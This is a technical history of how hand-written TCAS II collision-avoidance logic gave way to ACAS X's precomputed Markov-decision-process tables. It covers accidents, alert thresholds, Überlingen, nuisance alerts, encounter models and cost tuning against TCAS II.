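# The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory and the origins of the ACAS X aircraft collision-avoidance system

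## TCAS II and the limits of hand-written rules, 1956–2008

Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that detect an impending mid-air collision and advise a manoeuvre to avoid it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre in Lexington, Massachusetts, devised the method for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then brought in other organisations to develop the system. Mykel Kochenderfer led much of the work, which began several years before he moved to Stanford University in 2013. He directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory there.

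ACAS X is the intended successor to TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that large airliners carry worldwide. Engineers wrote TCAS II's logic by hand as a set of rules over several decades, while ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculated in advance. TCAS II was by most measures a success, so the case for replacing it depends on what its rules do and where they fail.

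### Three collisions and a mandate

In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Congressional hearings followed, and the FAA was established in 1958 (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2012). Work on an onboard warning system began soon after the accident. Early designs bounced radar pulses off the other aircraft, which gave a poor estimate of its altitude. They also lacked a radio link that would let two aircraft coordinate their manoeuvres.

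In the 1970s developers turned to the transponder, the radio unit that answers a ground radar's interrogation with data such as the aircraft's altitude. Airliners and many private aircraft already had one, so an airliner that could interrogate transponders itself would gain protection against most traffic without anyone else buying new equipment. The FAA's first system of this kind was suited only to airspace with little traffic. After an airliner and a light aircraft collided over San Diego in 1978, killing 144 people, the agency expanded the effort. It renamed the system TCAS in 1981.

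Another collision, over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986, and the next year Congress ordered the FAA to require TCAS II. After an extension, airliners with more than 30 seats had until the end of 1993 to install it. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how the International Civil Aviation Organization mandated it worldwide in 2003 and extended the mandate in 2005 to aircraft with more than 19 seats.

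### From projection to advisory

TCAS II interrogates nearby transponders about once a second. It computes range from the time a reply takes to arrive, reads altitude from the reply, and estimates bearing with a directional antenna. The bearing is too rough to show whether a left or a right turn would help, so TCAS II advises only vertical manoeuvres. A traffic advisory (TA) warns the pilots that another aircraft is near and prompts them to look for it, but does not instruct them to manoeuvre. A resolution advisory (RA) instructs them to climb, descend or level off, or tells them not to climb or not to descend.

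The decision to alert rests on time more than distance. The logic extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and estimates the time to their closest approach:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{range}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

Two airliners 12 nautical miles apart and closing head-on at a combined 900 knots have a τ of 48 seconds. At cruising altitude, the threshold is 48 seconds for a TA and 35 seconds for an RA.

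Time alone fails when aircraft close slowly. One overtaking another at 20 knots would come within about 0.2 nautical miles before a 35-second threshold tripped. The designers therefore added a minimum range, called DMOD, and modified the formula so that τ reaches zero there. A similar test covers altitude. It uses the time until the two aircraft reach the same height or, if they are already close vertically, a fixed threshold in feet. An RA requires the intruder (the other aircraft) to meet both the range and the altitude criteria. The values change with height, as the FAA sets out in its introductory booklet on TCAS II Version 7.1:

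| Own altitude (ft) | TA time (s) | RA time (s) | RA minimum range, DMOD (nautical miles) | RA altitude threshold (ft) | Vertical separation sought (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 | no RAs | – | – | – |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 0.20 | 600 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.35 | 600 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 0.55 | 600 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 0.80 | 600 | 400 |
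| 20,000–42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 700 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 800 | 700 |

Once an intruder meets the RA criteria, the logic models a climb and a descent for the aircraft carrying the system. In each case, it assumes that the pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates at 0.25 g to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, while the intruder continues in a straight line. The logic selects the direction that leaves more vertical separation at closest approach, with a strong bias against crossing the intruder's altitude. If the non-crossing manoeuvre achieves the separation in the last column of the table, the logic selects it even where crossing would give more.

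The logic chooses the strength of the advisory last. It tries a set of vertical rates in the chosen direction and selects the one that disturbs the flight least while still giving enough separation. In an example from Kuchar and Drumm, an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute and needs 400 feet of separation. Slowing the descent to 500 feet per minute is enough. If the intruder were 100 feet higher, the advisory would be "don't descend", and if it were 200 feet higher, the advisory would be "climb".

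This basic logic fits on a page, but the full specification is far longer because aircraft do not always fly straight and pilots do not always respond on time, so the designers added rules to compensate. One rule withholds the RA when the intruder's track is very uncertain, and another suppresses it when the aircraft seem likely to pass well apart horizontally. After the first RA, the logic keeps checking the encounter and may increase the advised vertical rate to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction. It assumes that pilots respond faster to these changes, after a delay of 2.5 seconds and with an acceleration of 0.35 g.

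When there are several intruders, TCAS II works out a resolution advisory (RA) for each one separately. If the RAs point the same way, it issues the strongest. If they conflict, it uses a set of heuristics to decide, and may tell the pilot not to climb or descend. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), the system by then contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost".

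### How much safer it made flying

Collisions are too rare to use as a measure of safety, so analysts count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, so a lower ratio means a safer system.

TCAS II did very well on this measure. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), it cuts collision risk by an estimated factor of about 8 when one aircraft has the system (a risk ratio of roughly 0.13), and about 62 when both have it and both crews comply (roughly 0.016). Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of European airspace gave a similar ratio of 0.02 for two compliant crews, but 0.23 when one of the two pilots did not respond. Most of the benefit of equipping both aircraft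 therefore depends on pilots responding as the logic assumes.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo Boeing 757 and a Russian Tu-154 passenger jet collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, although both carried working TCAS units. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

Air traffic control had let the two aircraft come too close at 36,000 feet. Forty-three seconds before impact, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, their TCAS issued an RA to climb, and the DHL aircraft received a matching RA to descend. The DHL pilots followed their RA while the Russian pilots obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The two systems then told the Russian crew to climb faster and the DHL crew to descend faster. A reversal would probably have saved them by telling the Russian crew to descend, as they were already doing, and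 the DHL crew, who were following their RAs, to climb.

The logic did allow reversals, but under four conditions, which Kuchar and Drumm list:

- Only the aircraft with priority could start one. Priority belonged to the aircraft whose transponder had the lower identification number.
- The current RA had to be heading for too little separation.
- The reversed RA had to promise enough.
- The aircraft had to be at least 100 feet apart vertically, to prevent reversals just as they crossed.

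The Russian aircraft had priority. Its TCAS kept projecting the climb it had advised, even though the aircraft was descending. Until the last few seconds, the projected climb cleared the DHL aircraft comfortably, so the second condition was not met. Giving priority to the DHL aircraft would probably not have helped either, because the two stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically throughout and the fourth condition would have blocked the reversal.

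The crew arguably caused this accident by disregarding the RA, and better training was certainly part of the remedy. But researchers monitoring European airspace identified ten events, including Überlingen, in which an aircraft flew against its RA, TCAS did not reverse the RA, and a collision or near miss followed. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated that such situations arose more than fifty times a year over Europe and might produce a collision every four years.

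Ordinary pilot behaviour also differed greatly from the model. Lincoln Laboratory examined responses to climb RAs around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006. Pilots responded within 5 seconds and reached 1,500 feet per minute, as the model assumed, in only 13% of cases. In 63% they moved the right way but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they moved the wrong way. Some of the pilots who moved the wrong way had probably seen the intruder and judged the RA unnecessary.

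A pilot who follows an RA in the right direction but responds late may not gain enough separation. A level aircraft that receives a climb RA 25 seconds before closest approach gains about 460 feet if the pilot responds as modelled. With a 10-second delay it gains about 335 feet, less than the logic's 350-foot target for altitudes between 5,000 and 10,000 feet.

Eurocontrol-funded researchers proposed two changes to the reversal rules. TCAS would check whether its own aircraft was moving as advised, and the 100-foot condition would be dropped. Lincoln Laboratory simulated encounters in which both aircraft had TCAS and one crew ignored its RA. Among the encounters whose outcome the proposal altered, it increased separation in 92%, prevented an NMAC in 22% and caused one in 2%. Version 7.1 of the TCAS II standard, approved in June 2008, added reversal logic for such vertical chases.

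The repair dealt with a particular geometry, but TCAS II still predicted a single future for each aircraft and relied on written exceptions for cases where that prediction was wrong. Kochenderfer and colleagues argued in 2012 that general robustness required a change of design, and the Boston figures support that argument more strongly than the accident alone does.

### Alerts in ordinary traffic

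A nuisance alert is an advisory issued when the aircraft are safely and legally separated. TCAS II produces many of them in the United States, largely because its altitude threshold for an RA is greater than the vertical separation some aircraft are required to keep. Aircraft flying under instrument rules keep 1,000 feet of vertical separation from one another, but only 500 feet from aircraft whose pilots are flying by sight in clear weather. The RA threshold is at least 600 feet, so two aircraft flying level at their correct altitudes, 500 feet apart, will set off an RA if they pass close enough horizontally.

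FAA monitoring found that more than 80% of recorded alerts in busy terminal areas occurred during normal operations (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*). Visual separation of 500 feet accounted for 51% of all recorded alerts, airport traffic patterns for 15%, approaches to parallel runways for 12% and controlled 1,000-foot separation for 6%.

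*Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) covered 36,689 RAs from five terminal areas in 2008 and 2009. In 51% of them, both aircraft were level and 500 feet apart. The share linked to 500-foot spacing rises to 66% when encounters in which at least one aircraft was levelling off are included. Another 7% involved aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart. In those cases, the straight-line projection carried a climbing or descending aircraft through the altitude at which its crew meant to stop.

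The same study contains the best defence of TCAS II on this point. In 90% of the level encounters with 500-foot spacing, the only RA was "monitor vertical speed", which means the pilots should keep doing what they are doing. The designers chose this deliberately, because a sudden manoeuvre at that spacing leaves very little time to react. Only about 15% of the RAs linked to 500- or 1,000-foot spacing called for a climb or descent. Olszta and Olson concluded that the system was generally working as designed, and they warned that any attempt to remove these alerts had to consider the effect on safety.

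So the headline percentages overstate the disruption, but the disruption was real. An RA is a stressful interruption even when it requires no maneuver, and Kuchar and Drumm warned that unnecessary RAs may lead pilots to distrust the system. Around Boston they counted one RA for every 116 flight hours, about ten times the usual rate in European terminal airspace, where visual separation is rarer. The FAA also planned to let aircraft fly closer together as navigation improved, which would have put more legal traffic inside the alerting thresholds.

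### Why not just fix the rules?

Each rule in TCAS II acts on the output of others, so raising or lowering one threshold can shift collision risk and alert rates elsewhere in ways that are hard to predict. When engineers tried to correct the part of the logic that estimates when horizontal separation might be lost, they encountered what Kochenderfer and colleagues called "unanticipated ripples in other parts of the logic". Version 7.1 contained only a few changes, but developing and validating it took nearly six years, according to Holland and colleagues.

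The designers also built the rules around one kind of surveillance, transponder replies, which give accurate range but poor bearing. With the newer Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position ("Out") and can receive the broadcasts of others ("In"). TCAS II can use ADS-B to track distant traffic with fewer interrogations, but it returns to active interrogation before an intruder comes close enough for an advisory. Basing advisories on the better ADS-B data would have meant reworking much of the logic and retuning many of its parameters.

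Aircraft performance set another limit. The standard manoeuvre requires a vertical rate of 1,500 feet per minute and the strengthened one 2,500, which many light aircraft cannot reach. Kochenderfer and colleagues judged that adapting TCAS for them would require a costly redesign. Unmanned aircraft posed a different problem because a remote pilot's commands take time to arrive. When Lincoln Laboratory simulated TCAS on the Global Hawk, a US Air Force drone, the risk ratio rose sharply once the response delay passed 10 to 15 seconds. With long enough delays, the aircraft was more likely to have an NMAC with TCAS than without it.

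## How Lincoln Laboratory replaced rules with a computed table, 2008–2011

The alternative to repairing TCAS II's rules was to replace them with advice computed in advance. Engineers would describe how aircraft move, how pilots respond, how sensors err and how bad each outcome is, and a computer would use that description to work out the best advice for every situation.

Kochenderfer developed the method with James Chryssanthacopoulos, a colleague at Lincoln Laboratory. Many of the underlying concepts came from their collaboration with Leslie Kaelbling, Tomás Lozano-Pérez and Selim Temizer at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Neal Suchy managed the TCAS programme at the FAA, and his office sponsored a first study of the method in the 2009 fiscal year, which began in October 2008. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, Suchy recognised the method's potential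 and built a programme to pursue it.

### An early attempt with general-purpose solvers

Some of the earliest work concerned unmanned aircraft, which range from under a pound to many tons and carry very different sensors. Writing and certifying separate logic for every combination of aircraft and sensors would be very difficult. *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2009) describes an attempt to generate the logic automatically. The team modeled collision avoidance as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a decision-maker makes repeated choices while knowing the current state only as a probability distribution. They then solved it with SARSOP, a publicly available program that finds approximate solutions to any POMDP.

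The difficulty was the number of possible states. Fully describing two aircraft takes 26 variables, and splitting each into just two bins would give about 67 million states. The team reduced the problem to five variables and, in one version, 2,886 states. The solver SARSOP needed about half an hour to find a reasonable policy for a problem with 3,000 states. Adding a couple of bins to each variable raised the number of states to over 9,000 and the time to more than five hours.

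In 15,000 simulated encounters, the computed logic had a risk ratio of 0.003 with a TCAS-type sensor, against 0.061 for TCAS II. The comparison favoured the computed logic, as Temizer and colleagues acknowledged, because the unmanned aircraft manoeuvred instantly while the simulated TCAS pilot took five seconds to respond. The unmanned aircraft also manoeuvred far more, with an average vertical speed of 14 feet per second, against 5 with TCAS. A crude rule that always accelerated away from the intruder's altitude had an even lower risk ratio, below 0.00001, but its average vertical speed was 33 feet per second. Risk ratios therefore need to be considered together with the amount of manoeuvring.

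The coarse grid also caused errors. An intruder crossing a wide bin kept producing the same reading, so it seemed to be standing still. When it entered the next bin, the system greatly overestimated its speed.

Other researchers looked for ways to avoid the grid. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Using Monte Carlo Real-Time Belief Space Search* (Wolf, 2009) explored searching for a good action in real time. Temizer and colleagues noted as a drawback that online methods relying on random sampling are not fully predictable. *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs*, by Bai, Hsu and colleagues, used a solver that did not need discrete states.

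The work that led to ACAS X simplified the problem instead. *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, by Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues (August 2010), kept the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) for uncertain sensors but used a plain Markov decision process (MDP) for sensors that locate the intruder precisely. An MDP is far easier to solve because the current state is known and only the future is uncertain.

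### The Markov decision process

An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ and a cost function $C(s,a)$. The transition function gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. This probability can depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant to what happens next. A solution, or policy, assigns an action to every state, and the best policy has the lowest expected total cost.

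Dynamic programming finds that policy by working backwards from the final moment. Let $J_k(s)$ be the lowest expected cost from state $s$ with $k$ steps left. The Bellman recursion, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, is

$$J_k(s,a)=C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J_{k-1}(s'),\qquad J_k(s)=\min_a J_k(s,a).$$

At the final step, $J_0(s)$ is the cost of ending in state $s$, which is high for a collision and zero otherwise. The logic table stores $J_k(s,a)$, the expected cost of each possible advisory in each state. Because $J_{k-1}$ already accounts for everything that can happen later, the computer does not have to list the possible flight paths, which outnumber the particles in the universe.

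A small example illustrates the calculation, using invented numbers rather than ones from ACAS X. Altitude relative to the intruder is divided into cells, and being in cell 0 at time 0 is a collision, which carries a penalty of 100. Each step of alerting carries a penalty of 10. With no alert, the aircraft moves −1, 0 or +1 cells with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A climb advisory moves it 0, +1 or +2 cells with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and a descend advisory moves it 0, −1 or −2 cells with the same probabilities.

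One step before time 0, an aircraft in cell 0 with no alert has a 0.5 chance of staying there, so its expected cost is 0.5 × 100, or 50. With a climb alert, the expected cost is 10 for the alert plus 0.2 × 100 for the remaining risk, or 30. The computer does the same for the other cells, then uses the lowest cost in each cell to calculate the costs one step earlier.

| Steps left | Cell | No alert | Climb | Descend | Lowest cost |
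|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | +1 | 25 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| 1 | +2 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 22 | 22 | 20 |
| 2 | +1 | 12.5 | 12 | 32 | 12 |
| 2 | +2 | 2.5 | 10 | 22 | 2.5 |

Negative cells have the same costs with climb and descend exchanged. With two steps left, the best choice in cell 0 is to wait, even though the aircraft is level with the intruder. Climbing immediately adds a cost of 10 and most often leads to cell +1, where the aircraft needs a second alert. If it waits, it has an even chance of drifting to one side, and a single alert then removes the danger. In cell +1, where the aircraft is already on one side, climbing has a slightly lower cost than waiting.

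The real table does the same. When both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, it delays the alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up above the other. This avoids some unnecessary alerts and some advisories that would later need reversing. The delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS II had no such delay.

### From a demonstration to a working model

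The 2010 report by Kochenderfer and colleagues applied dynamic programming to a deliberately simple problem. Two aircraft approached head-on, 20 seconds from their closest point, and the system could issue one climb or descend advisory that it could not change afterwards. The pilot always responded after five seconds. A desktop computer solved the resulting 2.14-million-state problem within seconds. In one simulated encounter the new logic prevented a near mid-air collision that TCAS II did not, and in another the reverse happened.

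Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, removed most of these restrictions. Their system could strengthen or reverse an advisory, and their vertical model had five variables:

| Variable | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,000 to 1,000 ft, every 100 ft | 21 |
| Own vertical rate | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min, every 250 ft/min | 21 |
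| Intruder's vertical rate | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min, every 250 ft/min | 21 |
| Time to loss of horizontal separation | 0 to 40 s, every second | 41 |
| Previous advisory and the pilot's response to it | – | 23 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 8.7 million states. In the model, the intruder accelerates up or down at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. So does the aircraft carrying the system, except when its pilot is manoeuvring to follow an advisory. Unlike the straight-line projection in TCAS II, this model includes some probability that the intruder will level off or start to descend.

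The model penalizes an NMAC by 1, an alert or a reversal by 0.01, and a strengthening by 0.009. A reward of 0.0001 for every second without an alert favors ending an advisory once the danger has passed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos chose these values "somewhat arbitrarily", and the ACAS X team later tuned the logic at length.

They tested the table on a million head-on encounters designed to be difficult. There were 3 NMACs with the table and 169 with TCAS II. The table also issued 31% fewer alerts and about one-twentieth as many reversals, but it strengthened its advisories more than twice as often. This test favoured the table because the simulated aircraft moved exactly as the model assumed. A harder test used encounters from a separate model fitted to nine months of radar data. In that test, an NMAC was still only about one-thirteenth as likely with the table as with TCAS II,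 at almost the same alert rate.

Wrong assumptions still affected the advice. The head-on model assumed that a pilot always took five seconds to respond, though a real pilot might respond sooner. Under that assumption, an alert in the last five seconds added a penalty and could not help, so the table never started one then.

By 2012 the problem had as many as 10 million states. Optimising the logic took about 10 minutes on one processor thread of a desktop computer, and the table occupied about 300 MB. Kochenderfer and colleagues noted that this would not have been feasible when engineers first developed TCAS.

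### Why one time variable is enough

Real encounters also involve horizontal motion. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos described it with the range to the intruder, the relative speed and the direction of relative motion, which together gave about 730,000 horizontal states. A table covering every combination of these with the roughly 213,000 vertical and advisory states would have exceeded a terabyte.

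They avoided this because the advisories are purely vertical. A climb does not change where the two aircraft are heading horizontally, so the only horizontal fact the vertical logic needs is how long it will be before the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally. They called this time $\tau$ and calculated two tables separately. One gives the cost $J_k(s_c,a)$ of each advisory in vertical state $s_c$ if $\tau$ is $k$ seconds. The other gives the probability $D_k(s_u)$ that $\tau$ is $k$ seconds when the horizontal state is $s_u$. In flight, the system combines them:

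$$J(s,a)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}D_k(s_u)\,J_k(s_c,a)+D_{\bar K}(s_u)\,J_{\bar K}(s_c,a)$$

The last term covers the chance that the intruder does not come that close within the time limit $K$. The sizes of the two tables add instead of multiplying, so together they take up about 500 MB.

Using a distribution for $\tau$ mainly reduced unnecessary alerts. In a million simulated three-dimensional encounters, the system had 2 NMACs and alerted in 54% of encounters. With a single estimate of $\tau$, calculated as range divided by closing speed, it had 1 NMAC but alerted in 94%. TCAS II had 101 NMACs and alerted in 99%. The single estimate cannot distinguish an intruder on a collision course from one that will pass well to the side, whereas the distribution assigns some probability to a safe pass.

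The shortcut works less well when two aircraft fly nearly parallel. The calculation stops when they come within 500 feet horizontally, which is reasonable for a head-on encounter that is over in a second. Aircraft on similar headings can stay that close for much longer and may still need an advisory. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore repeated the final step of the calculation five times so the system could alert even when $\tau$ was zero.

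### Pilots who may not respond

The assumption of a fixed five-second response had often failed around Boston. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer replaced it with a probability that the pilot responds at each step. In the 2011 report, a pilot who has not yet followed a first advisory has a one-in-six chance of starting to do so each second, for an average delay of five seconds. For later advisories, the chance is one in four and the average delay is three seconds.

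The system cannot detect whether the pilot has decided to comply with an advisory, so it keeps a probability for each possibility and updates it from the aircraft's vertical rate. In 500,000 simulated encounters, logic optimised for a fixed delay had more near mid-air collisions when pilots behaved differently from the model, while logic optimised for random delays was less sensitive to such differences.

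This addresses the problem of Überlingen more generally than another reversal rule would, but the 2011 version did not allow for pilots who deliberately fly against the current advisory, as the Russian crew had done. Its simulated pilots could respond late, ignore an advisory or, in one version, continue to follow the previous one. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledged this limitation and suggested building a more realistic model from radar recordings of pilots' responses.

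### Looking up an uncertain state

The table solves an MDP, so each entry assumes that the system knows exactly where both aircraft are. In flight it does not. The sensor model in the 2011 report had a standard deviation of 50 feet in range and 10 degrees in bearing, and it rounded altitude to the nearest 25 feet. The real problem is therefore a POMDP. The system represents its knowledge by a belief state $b$, which gives a probability $b(s)$ for every state. After action $a$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes' rule updates it:

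$$b'(s')\propto O(s',o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

Here $O(s',o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ in state $s'$. An exact solution would need the best action for every possible belief, which is usually infeasible to compute. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used an approximation called QMDP, which averages the costs in the MDP table over the current belief and selects the cheapest action:

$$\pi(b)=\arg\min_a\sum_s b(s)\,J(s,a)$$

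In the invented example, suppose one step remains and the aircraft is equally likely to be in cell +1 or cell +2. Climbing carries a penalty of 10 in either cell. Giving no alert carries a penalty of 25 in cell +1 and none in cell +2, an average of 12.5, so the system issues a climb alert. If the probabilities are instead 0.3 for cell +1 and 0.7 for cell +2, the average falls to 7.5 and giving no alert is better.

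A simpler method would look up only the most likely state. With probabilities of 0.45 for cell +1 and 0.55 for cell +2, it would issue no alert because cell +2 is safe. QMDP would select a climb, which has an expected cost of 10 compared with 11.25 for no alert, because cell +1 is much more dangerous.

QMDP assumes that all uncertainty about the state will disappear at the next step, so it never chooses an action in order to learn more. This known weakness makes it perform badly in problems where some actions reveal much more than others. It matters less for collision avoidance, because climbing or descending hardly affects how well the sensors locate the intruder. QMDP can still choose to delay an alert, because the benefit of waiting comes from seeing how the aircraft move next, which the MDP already takes into account.

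With realistic sensor errors, a near mid-air collision was about half as likely with the table as with TCAS II in encounters based on radar data. The table alerted in 20% of encounters, compared with 50% for TCAS II, but it again strengthened advisories more often, in 11% of encounters compared with 1%. It was also more sensitive than TCAS II to bearing errors when the aircraft met almost head-on, because these errors could make its estimate of the intruder's course wrong and prevent an alert.

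### Costs set by hand, and a table that does not learn

Some requirements are hard to include in the MDP. For example, a descend advisory is dangerous close to the ground, but adding height above ground as a state variable would multiply the size of the table. Katz and colleagues explain that ACAS X instead adds costs to the table's values during lookup. One such cost discourages descend advisories at low altitude. To enforce coordination, the system also adds a large cost to every climb advisory if the other aircraft sends a "do not climb" message.

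ACAS X also does a calculation at lookup when there are several intruders. It finds the cost of each advisory against each intruder, takes the highest cost for each advisory, and selects the advisory for which that cost is lowest. This replaces the heuristics that TCAS II uses when its advisories conflict. ACAS X still has some hand-written logic, since engineers choose the lookup costs and when to apply them.

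The table is fixed before flight and does not learn from experience. In their 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues considered reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by interacting with the world. They thought it might be unsuitable for a safety system that authorities have to standardise and certify, because the system's behaviour would change over time. But they said engineers could use such methods to find a policy during development, then freeze and test it. With ACAS X, manufacturers can install a new table without changing the code.

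A fixed table is still hard to certify, because nobody can read millions of costs and see what the system will do. The 2010 report left open whether the table should go on board or only help engineers improve the written rules. It also warned that the safety community would need confidence in the method that produced the logic. Plots of the chosen advisory make the system's behavior easier to check, as does a second use of dynamic programming. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used it to calculate the probability of an NMAC from every one of the 8.7 million states, which took eight seconds in total. They estimated that running separate simulations from every state would take 17 years, even at one minute per state.

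## Tuning ACAS X and testing it against TCAS II, from 2011

In simulation, the 2011 table led to far fewer NMACs than TCAS II, but Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had chosen its costs almost arbitrarily. Making the table acceptable to pilots and air traffic controllers took several more years of simulation, adjustment and flight testing. Most of that work concerned ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant to replace TCAS II on airliners.

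### Where the test encounters came from

The developers drew their test encounters from four sources, which Kochenderfer and colleagues described in 2012. One was a collection of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had alerted, recorded around busy US airports. The team replayed the flight paths to see what each system would have advised. The recordings include the legal 500-foot passes that cause many nuisance alerts. They leave out encounters in which only ACAS X would alert, so comparisons of alert rates based on them are biased towards ACAS X.

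Recorded traffic contains too few NMACs to measure safety, so the team used an encounter model, a statistical model that generates realistic close encounters. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes how Lincoln Laboratory built it. From December 2007 to August 2008, the laboratory collected data from 130 radars across the United States, which yielded about 1,600 relevant encounters a day. The first such model, from 1984, had used 12 radar sites and covered only vertical motion.

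The new model consists of Bayesian networks, in which arrows between variables show which ones directly affect others. One network describes how an encounter starts, including the aircraft's altitude, speed and vertical rate. Another describes how the motion changes from one moment to the next. For aircraft flying without air traffic control, for example, the next vertical rate depends on the current vertical rate, the altitude band and the type of airspace. The team obtained the probabilities by counting how often each value followed each combination of values in the radar data.

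The team chose the arrows by scoring candidate networks against the radar data, and settled on a network with 9,296 parameters. A network with no arrows would need only 16, but it would leave out real connections, such as the fact that fast turns rarely occur together with fast climbs. Including every possible arrow would require 7.65 million parameters, far more than the data could support.

To generate an encounter, a computer draws a starting situation at random from the first network, then draws each following moment from the second. Because NMACs are rare even in simulation, analysts can generate dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and give each one less weight to compensate.

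The other two sources covered situations that random sampling would rarely produce. Procedure-specific models generated operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, sometimes with a pilot or controller error added. For stress tests, the team altered pairs of flight paths recorded before the introduction of TCAS until they went beyond anything in the radar data.

The main safety measure was the risk ratio. Analysts also separated induced NMACs, which would not have happened without the system, from unresolved ones, which happened with or without it. To assess operational suitability, they counted alerts in encounters that were not dangerous, especially alerts that told a pilot to climb or descend. They also counted reversals, which can confuse pilots, and advisories to cross the intruder's altitude, which pilots are reluctant to follow.

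### Fifteen months of tuning

Holland and colleagues describe how the team tuned ACAS X. The team simulated ACAS X and TCAS in the same encounters, compared the results and examined hundreds of encounters individually. Experts ranked the faults they found. Engineers then identified the costs that caused each fault, changed them or added new ones, and calculated a new table. They did this nine times in fifteen months, and required ACAS X to equal or beat TCAS on every measure.

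The first table was safer than TCAS, but pilots could not have used it. It reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS, and in one encounter it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite. Compared with TCAS, the first table issued 54% more altitude-crossing advisories, while the ninth issued 53% fewer.

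Disruptive advisories took longer to fix. The first three tables alerted less often than TCAS overall but issued more advisories to climb or descend. The engineers raised the general penalty for alerting and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical rate and the current one. Later tables replaced many of these advisories with instructions to level off or monitor vertical speed.

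A drawback of this change was that ACAS X strengthened its advisories 6% more often than TCAS, because it started with the mildest one that seemed safe and strengthened it if necessary. TCAS often starts with a strong advisory and then weakens it. In the tests, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

*Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013) lists the penalties after several rounds of tuning: 0.65 for an NMAC, 0.008 for a reversal, 0.005 for a strengthening and 0.0023 for an ordinary alert. Other penalties aside, an ordinary alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than about 0.35 percentage points (0.0023 ÷ 0.65).

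Some penalties apply only in particular situations. If two aircraft are more than 650 feet apart vertically and closing at less than 2,000 feet per minute, an advisory that requires a change of vertical rate carries a penalty of 0.1. Such an advisory is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by about 15 percentage points. This strongly discourages advisories to aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart.

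The 2011 model had five costs and rewards, while Asmar's list has 21. Experts now chose models and costs instead of writing rules, and some of the costs look much like the thresholds in TCAS II. But a cost is easier to change than a threshold, because dynamic programming recalculates the whole table with the new cost.

The engineers still needed simulations to find out what effect a new cost had, as the ten reversals showed. Nine rounds in fifteen months was still fast compared with the nearly six years spent on Version 7.1 of TCAS II, though those six years included validation as well as design.

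### How the two systems compared

In 2012 Kochenderfer and colleagues reported a risk ratio of 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, a reduction of 46%. They give the reduction as 47% in one place and 54% in another. The 54% may be a mistake, since 0.0480 is 54% of 0.0896.

ACAS X issued 56% fewer alerts than TCAS II when aircraft passed 500 feet apart vertically, and 78% fewer at 1,000 feet. In one 500-foot encounter, TCAS II first issued an advisory to descend through the intruder's altitude, reversed it to a climb two seconds later and then advised levelling off. ACAS X issued a single "do not descend" advisory, which probably matched what the pilot already intended.

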